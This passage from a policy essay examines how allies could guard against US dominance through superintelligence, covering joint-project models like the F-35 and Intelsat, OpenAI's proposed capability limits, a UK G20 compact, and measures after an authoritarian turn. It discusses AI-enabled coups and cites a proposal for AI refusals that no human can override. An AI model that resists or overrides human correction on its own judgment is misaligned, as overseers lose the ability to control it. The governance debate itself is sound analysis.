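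Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners received work and access partly according to what they paid. That programme also shows that a partner's rights may give it little protection. The United States removed Türkiye from it in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, although Turkish companies were making parts for the aircraft. Allies in the AI project could slow it by leaving while it still needed their chips, but not once it had superintelligence.

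The partners would still learn much more than outsiders. Belfield argues that they would have to know when a training run was due, how long it would take and how much computing power it would use. It would also be harder for a president to prepare a surprise attack without allied staff noticing. This information would help most before the United States became dominant, when the allies could still respond.

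In Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, the leading member gave up control over time. Comsat, an American company, managed the organisation at first and held about 61% of the shares. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the network and limited any member to 40% of the votes. Similar rules in an AI project could prevent the United States from changing a model's specification on its own.

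However, the United States needed Intelsat's other members because an international call required a ground station at each end, whereas a country with superintelligence might not need any partners. The US government also kept control of the rockets. In 1974 it launched a Franco-German communications satellite only after the two countries agreed not to use it commercially. An Intelsat for AI would therefore need its chips and model weights spread across several countries, so that the largest member could not override the others' votes by cutting off their access.

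### OpenAI's proposed limits

A limit on AI capability could prevent any country from becoming dominant. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

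Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gave each correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity would be 8, and a better model would score lower. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier. Perplexity scores are easy to compare if every model is tested on the same text, but they do not show what a model would agree to do or who controls it.

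The proposal gives other states no formal say. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the proposal does not specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal leaves "society" to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Altman and Pachocki had earlier called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder. But OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, has a section headed "The United States should lead".

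Britain made a separate proposal on the same day. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that elected governments must shape AI's future (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, under which independent experts would check how developers manage risks. The G20 includes both great powers, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so Washington could block or ignore the compact.

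A shared ceiling on AI capability could help middle powers even if they did not set it, because it would give developers behind the leader time to catch up. It would have to cover secret government models, or the state most able to dominate others would be exempt. Middle powers could also ask for a limit on how many months the leader's best model may be ahead of the one its allies can use.

Burnham and OpenAI both insist that humans stay in control of AI, but Davidson's strongest safeguard works only if no human can override the AI's refusal. A government could support human control for now and Davidson's plan later, but not both at once.

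### After an authoritarian turn

Most of the seven measures assume that American institutions still work. War powers matter only if Congress can enforce them, and rules about secret weapons matter only if its members can object without fear. Rules on staffing and internal use depend on officials who would resign or tell a journalist if the rules were broken. A ruler who controlled the courts and the press could ignore all these rules without repealing them. China has no independent legislature or courts, so these measures would offer little reassurance if it became the dominant power.

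Chips held abroad would still work as long as the ruler could not seize or replace them, and so would copies of model weights that allies could run themselves. Switches might also work, but a ruler might accept huge economic losses to stay in power. Partners in a jointly owned project would keep only the parts outside the ruler's reach, so Belfield's design, which puts the computers in the United States, would protect them much less than one spread across several countries.

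Refusals built into AI models might outlast the institutions that required them. A model built to refuse to help a president seize power at home, one of the dangers *AI-Enabled Coups* describes, could also be built to refuse to attack allies, and the same inspectors could test for both. But an aspiring autocrat would probably try to remove those refusals first, and allies would learn of this only if they had their own people inside the project.

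Allies would need all these protections in place before the United States turned authoritarian, while its government could still agree to them. American politicians who fear what their opponents might do with superintelligence also have reason to agree, because a limit that protects Canada from a future president could also protect them.
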